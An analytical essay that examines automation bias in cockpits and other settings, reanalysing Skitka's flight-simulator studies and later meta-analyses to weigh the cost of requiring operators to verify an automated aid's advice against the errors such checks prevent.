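# Requiring operators to consult several information sources before acting on an automated aid, and what this costs in efficiency

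## Automated aids, the errors they invite and the idea of a required second source

A decision aid detects events, gives a diagnosis or recommends an action, but leaves the action to a human operator. Operators in cockpits, power stations and intensive care units have relied on such aids for decades because a computer can usually take in more information than a person and process it faster. The aids are sometimes wrong, and operators often act on them without checking anything else. One proposed remedy is to require operators to consult a second source before acting. This can prevent errors, but it uses up some of the time and effort that the aid saves.

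In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka wrote a test case modelled on an incident that other researchers had staged in a flight simulator. A pilot hears a loud bang in flight, the aircraft becomes hard to handle and there is a smell of smoke. The flight management system, the on-board computer that monitors engines, fuel and electrics, flashes a message that reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning that engine off. But the engine gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The aircraft has only two engines, so a pilot who shuts down the good one may not reach an airport.

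The computer here is the decision aid. A pilot who reads the gauges before touching the engine controls is doing verification, which means checking an aid's output against information that does not come from the aid. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice when other available information contradicts it. A pilot makes this error by shutting down engine 1 on the computer's advice when the gauges correctly contradict it, whether the pilot disregarded the gauges or never looked at them.

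In another version of the story, engine 2 begins to fail and its needle moves into the red, but no message appears. A pilot who misses the failure because the computer did not report it makes an omission error.

Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. An operator can have this habit for years without making either error, as long as the aid happens to be right. The bias also occurs outside cockpits and emergencies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite plenty of evidence against the system's figures, the people relying on it believed that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

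### What automation contributes at each stage

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort the work a machine can take over into four classes, which roughly follow the stages in which people process information.

- **Acquiring information.** Sensors sample temperatures and pressures continuously, which no pilot could do while also flying.
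- **Analysing it.** The computer combines the readings, compares them with their limits and arrives at "fire in engine 1".
- **Deciding.** The computer picks one response, turning the engine off, out of the several that are possible.
- **Acting.** Someone or something cuts the fuel.

A designer can automate any of these stages slightly, heavily or completely. Flight management systems do some work at all four, since they detect faults, calculate fuel-efficient routes and can fly the aircraft. In the engine case, the computer handles the first three stages and leaves the last to the pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In the engine case, for example, the pilot's job is now to judge a recommendation.

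The evidence needed to catch a mistake depends on the stage at which it occurs. If the computer has combined good readings badly, the raw readings on the gauges will expose the mistake. If a temperature probe has failed, the gauges help only if they use a different probe. A recommendation can also be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct. Skitka gives the example of a car computer that advises the driver to pull over at once because of an engine problem, with no information on whether the neighbourhood is safe. The driver could check that advice by looking out of the window, but not by reading a second engine gauge.

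The value of a second source depends on its independence, meaning that its errors do not tend to occur in the same cases as the aid's. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and a gauge once in 50. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about one case in 5,000. If every error of the aid comes from a probe that it shares with the gauge, both are wrong in one case in 100, and a pilot who compares them will not catch any of the aid's errors.

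### Why operators stop checking

An aid is usually right, so most checks only confirm its advice and seem wasted. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice once in 200 cases and a check takes 30 seconds. An operator who checks every time spends 100 minutes for each piece of wrong advice caught. A check is worth making when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong advice and *c* the cost of the check. As aids improve, *p* falls, and the case for checking any single message gets weaker.

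Skipping a check can therefore be sensible, but operators do not redo this calculation for each message. A habit they formed on mistakes that did little harm carries over to the rare case where *L* is a lost aircraft and *c* is a glance at a dial. The habit also persists because an operator who never checks seldom finds out that the aid was wrong.

There is a second explanation, about responsibility. Skitka argues that people hand the main job of monitoring to the aid and then pay less attention themselves, and that they do this even after hearing that the aid is fallible and that the decisions remain theirs. Knowing the system well is not much protection either. Kahn and colleagues describe Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, testing the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. He wrote afterwards that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with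 emails and calls. (Autopilot steers the car itself, so it goes further than a decision aid, but the lapse of attention is the same.)

To address this problem, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires in its human factors standard that users have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation. The FAA's reason is that nobody can stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. It also warns of slower responses in emergencies and, in the long run, lost skills. A required check could be one such task if it gives the operator something to work out.

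Skitka thinks better aids would not remove the need for a second source, because no programmer can anticipate every contingency and some wrong advice will always reach the operator. But her argument does not show that the remaining errors will be common enough to justify checking every case. That depends on the numbers in the sum above, which differ greatly between a cockpit and a chatbot.

### The two proposals of 1998

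Operators can make a commission error because they never look at the other information, or because they look but discount it for not coming from the computer. If they discount what the gauges show, making them look will achieve little, and Skitka wrote that remedies would then be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to construct. She concluded, from studies in which people read both kinds of information side by side, that failure to look was the better explanation.

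Skitka drew two design proposals from that conclusion. The first was for systems that "encourage, if not demand" that operators seek out several sources of information before they can decide. The second was for workplaces in which the aid is not so salient and psychologically "loud" that it drowns out everything else. Salience is how strongly a piece of information draws attention compared with the others on display, so a flashing message is far more salient than a needle on a small dial. She put both proposals forward as goals for future research, along with training and the study of individual differences, and not as systems that anyone had built and shown to work.

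The proposals differ in what they require of the operator. Requiring several sources adds a step to the work. A quieter aid adds no step and leaves the pilot as free as before to ignore the gauges, but it makes them easier to notice. However, engineers make fire warnings loud for a good reason, and a pilot may respond late to a quieter one. Skitka's report also suggests that designers could avoid this risk by leaving the aid alone and presenting the other information just as prominently.

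### How strong a demand can be

"Encourage, if not demand" covers a wide range of designs. In the engine case they might look like this, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Other information is available.** The gauges are on the panel and the pilot may look at them. Some of the participants in Skitka's studies worked under this rule: they heard that they *could* verify the aid's directives.
2. **A prompt suggests checking.** The fire message arrives with the word "Verify" beside it, as it did for half of the participants in one of those studies.
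3. **An instruction requires checking.** Training or a written procedure lays down that the pilot *must* compare the message with the gauges. The controls work whether or not the pilot complies.
4. **The interface blocks action until a step is done.** The shutdown control does not respond until the pilot has opened the gauge display, or has typed in what it shows.
5. **A second person or system must agree.** The engine stops only if another pilot, or another fire detector with its own sensors, confirms the fault.

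Skitka also tested two-person crews, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The pilot did not have to wait for the co-pilot's consent, so this arrangement belongs nearer to the weak end of the range than the presence of a second person would suggest. A co-pilot who only reads the same flashing message is also hardly an independent source.

A prompt and a block may use the same words, but they work differently. A prompt does not change the operator's incentives. Checking still takes 30 seconds, skipping still takes no time, and whatever led the operator to skip the gauges before will lead to skipping them now. A prompt that accompanies every message also does not help the operator tell right advice from wrong. A block removes the option of skipping, so the operator spends time on the check in every case, including the great majority in which the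 aid was right.

A block can make the pilot open the gauge display but cannot make the pilot compare it with the message, and people can learn to click through a required page very fast. Having to type in the reading is harder to do mindlessly, but it takes longer. A designer will probably want an override for when the gauge is broken or there are only seconds to act, but if the override takes a single press, the block works only as a prompt.

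Tesla's record roughly illustrates the difference between prompts and blocks, although the company required drivers to pay attention to the road, not to consult a second source. Kahn and colleagues recount that in the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several prompts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made these alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver switches on Autosteer, the steering function. The update also introduced a block, which suspends Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. When Kahn and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear whether the update had worked, and the US road safety regulator had opened a new investigation in April 2024.

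### What a demand costs

Four costs need counting against the errors that a required check prevents.

The most obvious drawback of requiring a second source is the time it takes. If an aid saves 40 seconds on each case and the check takes 30, the check uses up three quarters of the saving. The average can mislead, because a 30-second delay matters little in an office but could be fatal in a burning aircraft.

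**Workload** is the attention and effort that the check draws away from other tasks. It can rise without causing a delay. A pilot who studies the gauges for longer may still finish on time but fly less accurately while doing so, which would be missed if only the decisions about the engine were measured.

Requiring a second source can lead operators to reject correct advice, which is the drawback people most easily overlook. Suppose that the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the second source in 80, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. Both will be right in 76 cases and both wrong in 1. They will disagree in the other 23, and the aid will be right in 19 of these. An operator who always sides with the second source therefore corrects 4 errors and introduces 19, while one who always sides with the aid gains nothing from the check. The check improves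 decisions only if the operator has some way of telling which 4 disagreements the aid got wrong, and requiring a second source does not provide one. Distrust of a good aid has also done harm in practice. Kahn and colleagues discuss a case involving AEGIS, a US Navy combat system, in which the bias was against the automation.

**Users' dislike** of a required step is a practical problem as well as a matter of comfort. They may rush the step, find a way round it or stop using the aid, and buyers may choose a rival product without it. Tesla's update left drivers able to ignore some of its safety features altogether. The company has an obvious reason to allow this, because the drivers it is trying to restrain are also its customers.

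## How much an automated aid gains: a simulated cockpit and the studies since

Requiring operators to check an aid is worth the lost efficiency only if the aid's mistakes cancel much of its benefit. Skitka measured both the benefit and the loss in the first of the five studies in her 1998 report, in which one group of students flew simulated flights with an aid and another flew the same flights without it. The aided group did better by only about 5 events in 100, gaining about 11 where the aid was right and losing about 6 where it was wrong or gave no message.

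### Eighty students and a hundred events

Each of the 80 undergraduates flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds on a desktop computer. The software, from NASA's Ames Research Center, imitated airline pilots' monitoring and tracking work on a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter a target circle kept drifting, and the participant used a joystick to keep it centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task never paused and needed more steady attention than any other. In another quarter the aircraft moved across a map, and the participant pressed a red or blue button each time it passed a triangle of that colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. A third quarter showed gauges. When a needle went into the red, the participant had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three went red at once. If the participant didn't respond within 10 seconds, the needle returned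 to normal and the event counted as missed.

The last quarter was for the aid, which only half of the participants had. It announced events and recommended what to do. The other participants worked from the map and gauges alone. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It gave no message for 6, and for another 6 it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Skitka told the aided participants that the aid might miss events or give faulty information, and that every other instrument was always right. All 40 remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate. These conditions were about as favourable to verification as an experiment can make them, because the second source was perfect, on the same screen and readable at a glance. A participant who checked the gauges and the map before every button press, and monitored them in between, could in principle have got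 everything right.

The aided participants got 88.67 events right on average and the unaided ones 83.68, a statistically significant difference. Tracking accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and they rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to improve tracking. The aid's only measured benefit was in accuracy on the events, so there was no measured saving in effort for a required check to use up.

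The participants also underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. They often followed its wrong directives even though they believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong. Those who guessed that wrong directives were more common made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1). In the text, Skitka interprets this result the opposite way, as if the people who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but the sign in her table supports the more natural reading. Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid let participants off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

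### Where the five events came from

Skitka does not break the difference of 5 events down, but her averages make it possible to do so.

| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 (implied) | −3.93 |
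| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The first row and the totals come from Skitka. The second row is calculated from her averages of 2.44 omission errors with the aid and 0.18 without it, and the aided figure in the third row from her average of 3.92 commission errors. The aided figures add up exactly to that group's total of 88.67. For the unaided group, the first two rows add up to 77.67, which is 6.01 short of the total. The unaided participants must therefore have been credited for all six events with a wrong directive, presumably because they had no directive to follow.

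That credit makes the third row slightly biased against the aid, because it compares people who faced the traps with people who did not. Without those six events, the aided participants got 86.59 out of 94 right and the unaided ones 77.67, a gain of nearly 9. But the aided participants also pressed a button wrongly about four times each. Whether to count those presses depends on what a wrong press does. It has little effect on a simulated gauge, but on an engine control it could cause the loss of the aircraft.

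The scoring also differed between the rows. For the six events without a message, Skitka counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the participant had noticed something. For the 88 ordinary events, only correct responses counted. This may be why the unaided group scored 97% on the first kind and 82% on the second, although they had no prompt for either. Some of the aid's 11-event gain may therefore have come from telling people which button to press rather than from alerting them to events they would have missed.

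One figure in the 1998 report is wrong. Its text gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the events without a message, but the group missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events, which is 59% accuracy. The study appeared the next year as a journal paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to an account of that paper in Aviation Today, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the aided group's error rate was 41% on omission events (those without a message), against 3% for the unaided group, and 65% on commission events. The 41% error rate confirms the 59% accuracy, and the 65% in the 1998 text looks like the commission error rate in the wrong place.

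According to the journal paper's abstract, participants without automation "out-performed" those with it. They did so on the six events that the aid missed, but not on the total in the 1998 report. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the aid did harm overall.

Even so, the errors took away about 6 of the 11 events gained, or 55%. A remedy that removed all the errors with no drawbacks would have more than doubled the aid's net benefit, and no remedy could have done more here. All but one of the students followed at least one of the six wrong directives, and about a quarter followed all six.

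### When a check pays

The condition for a worthwhile check, *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, assumed that operators would otherwise follow every piece of wrong advice. In Study 1, participants rejected about a third of the wrong directives even though they were not required to verify anything, so the condition overstates the benefit of a required check. It should count only the errors that people would have made without the requirement.

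Let *f* be the chance that the operator would follow a wrong directive if nobody required a check. Without the check, the expected loss per directive is *p* × *f* × *L*, where *p* is the share of directives that are wrong and *L* the loss from following one. A check that reveals the error with chance *q* reduces this to *p* × *f* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The difference between the two is what the check saves, and it has to exceed the cost of checking:

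*p* × *f* × *q* × *L* > *c*

In Study 1 the aid issued 94 directives, of which 6 were wrong, so *p* is 6.4%. Participants followed 3.92 of the 6 on average, so *f* is 65%. The gauges were always right, so *q* is 1 if the participant reads them properly. Multiplying these gives 4.2%, or one prevented error for every 24 checks. If a glance takes two seconds (Skitka did not time one), preventing an error takes 48 seconds of looking, not counting any effect on tracking.

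If the aid were much better and gave only one wrong directive in 1,000, with everything else the same, preventing one error would take about 1,530 checks. The checking time per prevented error would rise from 48 seconds to 51 minutes. Each check would be as effective as before, and the time would be 64 times as long only because errors would be so much rarer.

People may follow a better aid more readily, which would raise *f*. But *f* cannot exceed 1, so even if they always followed it, the number of checks would fall only to 1,000.

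With professional pilots, *f* may already be close to that limit. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. When a false fire message came up, virtually all shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. They then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In an experiment by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Since crews without the aid also made the error, the aid does not explain all such shutdowns.

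Wrongly shutting down an engine is also harmful enough to justify a great many checks. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times and pilots always obey it, a two-second glance is worthwhile as long as a wrong shutdown does more harm than losing 33 minutes of a pilot's attention, which it obviously does. The same glance would not be worthwhile for advice about a slightly shorter route. Even with better aids, then, checking remains worthwhile unless mistakes do little harm.

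This calculation still overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject correct advice. If it does so with probability *r*, and each such rejection causes a loss of *M*, the benefit falls by (1 − *p*) × *r* × *M*. In Study 1 the perfect gauges made *r* practically zero, but with a less reliable second source it could easily be 1%. Operators of the better aid would then reject about 10 correct directives in every 1,000 to avoid following at most one that is wrong.

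Omission errors need a separate calculation, because when the aid misses an event there is no directive to check, and the operator has to keep looking at the instruments. A needle stayed in the red for 10 seconds, so a participant would have had to look at least 400 times during the 67 minutes of flying to be sure of seeing every such event. If the same looks also took in the map, they would have prevented 2.44 errors, or one for every 164 looks. A participant who looked that often would be doing the same job as the unaided group. A rule that operators must verify each directive before acting on it would not have prevented these errors, which accounted for more than a third of what the aided group lost.

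### Whether such a gain is typical

Comparing a gain of 5 button presses with results from radiology or programming requires expressing it in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. The variance Skitka reports implies a standard deviation of about 9.9 events, so the aid's net gain was 0.50 standard deviations. The average participant with an aid did better than roughly 69% of those without one.

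This is close to the average for modern AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with mostly older kinds of AI, found a difference of 0.64.

The agreement is partly luck. About 93% of the variation between results in the 2026 data reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one aid. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains, so 0.53 may be too high. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check and don't claim it is a formal test of reliability. A second AI system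 from another developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors when it reviewed the numbers extracted from 30 papers.

Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms is a nearer comparison. Its best-known number is the reliability below which an aid leaves people worse off than no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated it from 16 studies in which the operator could see all the raw information that the aid had, so verification was always possible. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the calculation in *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. A straight line through the 35 scores crossed zero at 70% reliability,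 with a margin of error from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues then repeated the analysis using effect sizes. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they got a threshold of 65%, but the margin now ran from 39% to 72%. They also point out that only 2 of the 12 studies showed any harm from an aid, and that both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, they would have found no threshold. "About 70%" is a fair summary of a small and lopsided set of experiments, but designers should not treat it as a constant.

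Their table also includes Study 1, with an aid that is 88% reliable and an effect of zero, which they had to estimate because the published paper reported its data incompletely. The 1998 figures give a gain of 0.50 standard deviations instead. Both values are far below the 1.6 that their fitted line predicts for an aid that reliable. The number of tasks participants had may explain the gap. In 19 of the 34 comparisons, participants did only the aided task, and all 19 showed a benefit, some of them very large. In the other 15, participants did several tasks at once, as Skitka's did. The largest benefit among these was 0.97, and many of the effects were negative, so a gain of 0.50 is rather good for people who are busy with other tasks.

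Rein and colleagues suggest the number of tasks as one of several possible explanations but do not test it. The single-task experiments also differed in other ways, such as using artificial visual searches that are hard for people but easy for a machine.

An aid's effect on performance depends on how much of the job it takes over, as well as how often it is right. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, from filtering information up to choosing and carrying out actions. More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared an aid that analyses information with one that also recommends or selects the action.

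Automation had a weak effect on workload. People felt less burdened with more automation in six of twelve experiments and more burdened in two, while the other four found no relation. It was therefore not unusual that Skitka's participants noticed no relief.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that simple experiments do not reveal. They would rather build design principles from observations of complex work. Their doubt is reasonable for a simulated cockpit with a joystick and a few gauges, but it applies equally to the experiments in which automation did well.

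### Does human checking make a good aid worse?

So far the comparison has been with people working alone. When an aid is more reliable than its operator, the two together can also be compared with the aid acting by itself. The results are not encouraging for human oversight. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. For generative AI in 2026, the shortfall was 0.35 across the 171 comparisons in which researchers had also measured the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced it to 0.20.

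The 2024 analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were typical of tasks that involve making a decision, which include the work of operators using decision aids.

One could use this to argue against required checks. A person who reviews an aid's advice will correct some of its mistakes but also overrule some of its correct answers. As the aid improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overrule. At some level of reliability the harm must outweigh the benefit, and beyond that level, reviewing makes the results worse on average. Requiring more careful or more frequent review would then only add to the harm.

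Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *h* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *v* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. The person and the aid together get *a* × (1 − *v*) + (1 − *a*) × *h* of the cases right, which is better than the aid alone only if (1 − *a*) × *h* is greater than *a* × *v*.

Skitka's experiment had no condition in which the aid acted by itself, but a machine that carried out all the aid's directives would have got 88 events right. The aided participants, who also used the map and gauges, got 88.67 right, a net improvement of two thirds of an event. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, so *h* was 47%, but they failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the 88 events on which it was right, so *v* was 5.6%.

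With the same *h* and *v*, adding a person to an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000 would lower the share of events handled properly from 99.9% to 94.3%. Per 1,000 events, the person would correct about half a mistake on average and spoil 56 correct answers. To avoid lowering the share, the person could spoil no more than one correct answer in about 2,100.

The example is too harsh, however, because the 4.97 failures were probably not all decisions to reject the aid's advice. Participants had to notice the message and press the right button in time while steering with a joystick, and some of the failures must have been slips. The failures show what is lost by having a person carry out the aid's instructions, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone who stops to check will wrongly overrule it.

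Better evidence of wrongful overruling comes from experiments where the only task is to judge. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports one in which people chose between two answers with help from an aid that gave its own judgement and how certain it was. The aid was accurate enough to be right about 93% of the time if it was unbiased between the two answers. People used it so inefficiently that their results came close to the predictions of the least efficient models in the comparison, which the paper calls "strong automation disuse". Pairs of humans combined their judgements much more efficiently. Like Skitka's students, who relied on an aid too much when it was wrong, these participants failed to tell good advice from bad, but they erred by relying on the aid too little when it was right.

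One objection to the argument concerns its standard of comparison, which is the better of the person and the AI working alone. Researchers can identify the better one once the scores are in, but a hospital or an airline has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever had better luck in the experiment, so a combination could be as good as its stronger member and still appear to fall slightly short. This bias can explain a small deficit where people and AI are about equally good, but not the losses where the AI is clearly better.

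A more serious objection is that having a human review the advice differs from consulting another source. If a person looks at the same picture as the AI and is less skilled at reading it, there is no reason to expect an improvement. Skitka's gauges, by contrast, gave information that the aid lacked or had got wrong. They were always right, so a participant who consistently followed them would have comfortably outperformed the aid. The argument therefore counts against asking people to review advice without new information, and much less against having them consult a good independent source. Independent sources are hard to find in practice, though, since even two readers of the same mammogram can miss the same tumour.

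A statistical rule can also combine the answers in place of the person. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, note that when people and AI judge separately and such a rule merges their judgements, the combination regularly beats both members. Combinations do so less reliably when a person sees the AI's output and has to decide what to do with it.

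Their main reply is that experiments give people no chance to learn this. They recorded whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis found out the correct answer after each case. In the typical experiment, participants did 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions the combination tended to do slightly better than the better member alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, and without feedback it tended to do worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative.

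The pattern was clearer where the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31, and this time the range of uncertainty excluded zero. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although that range included zero. This makes sense if explanations can mislead as easily as they inform, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with good advice.

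This is still a comparison between different experiments. None of those in the 74 papers assigned feedback to participants at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other features that the 2024 meta-analysis recorded, and the direction of the results did not change. I give their explanation some weight, but not enough to assume that feedback would make a required check worthwhile. One reason is that operators may not get feedback soon enough or see enough failures to learn from it. A student in an experiment can see the right answer a second later, but a radiologist may wait years to learn about a missed cancer. An operator whose aid fails once in 1,000 cases will get very little practice in recognising its failures, however promptly the outcomes arrive.

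Weighting all errors equally can also mislead. Suppose following a wrong directive does harm *L* and failing to follow a correct one does harm *M*. With the near-perfect aid and the *h* and *v* from Study 1, the person's involvement is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 120 times *M*. The ratio could be that high if the directive is to shut down an engine that has merely started to run rough, because a needless shutdown may be far worse than a few minutes' delay. But if the directive concerns a real fire, ignoring it may be just as deadly as obeying a false alarm, which would put the ratio far below 120. A designer who cites high stakes to justify a check therefore has to consider the harm from both kinds of error.

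Removing the person altogether has a drawback that can't be seen by measuring accuracy in normal operation. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled suggest that people cope worse with a breakdown when the automation has been choosing the actions for them. If an airline took its pilots out of routine decisions because they made the results slightly worse, those pilots might be less able to cope when the computer failed.

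The most practical approach may be to check fewer cases and choose them better. Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, but that half of its mistakes fall among the 1% of cases it marks as uncertain. It is then wrong in 5% of those cases. If people would follow 65% of the wrong directives, as Skitka's participants did, a perfect check confined to the marked cases prevents one error for every 31 checks, compared with one for about every 1,530 if everything is checked. People also cannot make the other 99% of the advice worse, because they follow it as given, but the other half of the mistakes goes unchecked. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work between them, which is consistent with this approach, although they warn that their comparison cannot show that the division was the cause. The approach works only if the cases marked as uncertain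 reliably include the aid's mistakes, and Skitka's aid gave its six wrong directives without any indication of uncertainty.

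## Prompts to verify and equally visible instruments: tests of the first remedies

The easiest way to get operators to check an aid is to ask them to. In the second study of her 1998 report, Skitka told some students that they must verify every directive, showed some the word "Verify" beside each one, and gave some a co-pilot. None of these measures had a significant effect on the students' errors. Students who also learned about the errors people make with automated aids did better, but even they followed 43% of the aid's wrong directives.

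### Three ways of asking for a check

The 144 students formed 96 crews, 48 of one person and 48 of two. They used the same simulated cockpit as in Study 1, but every crew had the aid, and there were four flights instead of eight. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students again heard the same warning about it.

Crews received one of three kinds of training. In the normal training, they learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. In the must-verify training, they learned that they *must* do so every time. Students in the error training received the same instruction and also learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them, for example by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent. Half of all crews also saw the "Verify" prompt with every directive.

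The co-pilots shared the monitoring but not the controls, and they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which simulated navigation and radio work. Skitka had reasons to expect that a second person could either help or hurt, since people often try harder in company but also tend to make less effort when they share a task. In one experiment she cites, where people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

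| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (could verify) | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Error training | 2.59 | 43% |

The 64% for normal training is almost the same as the 65% in Study 1. Training was the only remedy with a significant effect on commission errors. Crews also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. No remedy changed that significantly, not even the error training, which explicitly dealt with omission errors. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), has the same pattern.

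The evidence for the training is weaker than the 1998 report suggests. Skitka gives an F value (the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them) of 12.80. If training made no difference, chance would produce a value that large in about 2 of 100,000 studies. But if the groups were equal in size, the averages and standard deviations she prints imply an F of only about 3.8, which chance would produce in about 3 of 100 studies. The variation between groups is about 12.6, so she may have printed that variation instead of F by mistake.

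The same numbers cast doubt on whether the error training worked better than the must-verify training, a comparison that matters more for design. In a comparison of three groups this size, two averages have to differ by about 1.1 errors to count as significantly different. People given the error training averaged 1.25 fewer errors than those given the normal training, which is enough, but only 0.72 fewer than those given the must-verify training. Skitka reports the smaller difference as significant too, although it falls short of 1.1. Since the error training included the instruction to verify, this comparison would show whether the explanation added anything. The instruction and the explanation together probably helped, but Study 2 can't establish how much each contributed.

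It also can't establish whether the improvement made other parts of students' performance worse, because Skitka reports no tracking accuracy or response times for Study 2, and no count of correct directives that students rejected. A student who has just heard a warning about bad directives may well become suspicious of good ones. One clear advantage of training over a required check is that it takes the operator's time once instead of with every directive.

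### How much the null results rule out

When an experiment finds no significant effect of a remedy, the remedy may do nothing, or the experiment may have been too small to detect its effect. Commission errors varied widely among crews in Study 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 out of a possible 6. With 48 crews who saw the prompt and 48 who didn't, Skitka had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the prompt prevented about one error per crew, or nearly a third of the errors crews made. If it prevented half an error per crew, her chance was about 27%.

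Adding a word to a screen takes almost no effort, so a prompt would be worth including even if it prevented only one error in ten, and an experiment of this size would usually miss such an effect. Still, for the result to be non-significant, the difference between crews with and without the prompt must have been less than about 0.75 errors. The crews with the prompt therefore still followed at least 2.9 of the six wrong directives on average. A designer might reasonably add the prompt but shouldn't rely on it.

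The result for the must-verify instruction is even less conclusive, because each training group had only about 32 crews. Crews told that they must verify made 0.53 fewer commission errors than crews with normal training, with a margin of error from 1.4 fewer to 0.4 more. This range includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of the error training, so the result doesn't show that instructions don't work.

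Skitka had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from a type of training only if it prevented more than two thirds of omission errors. No remedy detectably reduced these errors, but one that prevented a third of them would probably have gone undetected.

The null result for the co-pilot is more informative, because one would naturally expect a second person to have a large effect. Crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid didn't announce. If a lone student misses that many, two students who watch independently and speak up about what they see will both miss an event only about 10% of the time. That would be 1.3 fewer omission errors out of 6, a drop that Skitka's experiment would have detected more than 90% of the time. So the co-pilots did not act as independent second monitors. They may have relied on the same aid, or they may have been busy doing multiplication. The experiment can't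 separate these explanations, and a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have been more useful.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Study 2 recorded whether students made errors, but not whether they checked the gauge. One student may have ignored the word "Verify", while another obeyed it, saw that the gauge was normal and pressed the button anyway. The study would have recorded the same commission error for both.

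Skitka set out two rival accounts of such errors. In what she calls "short-circuited analysis", people act on the directive before looking at anything else. In the discounting account, they look at the gauges but give them too little weight because the contrary advice comes from a computer. Aviation Today's article on her work lists explanations that support each account. People like short cuts, and they slack off when sharing a job with a computer much as they do with human partners. Either habit would stop them looking at the gauges. But people also tend to defer to computers as authorities, and a pilot who hasn't followed events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. In that case, looking at the gauges won't prevent the error.

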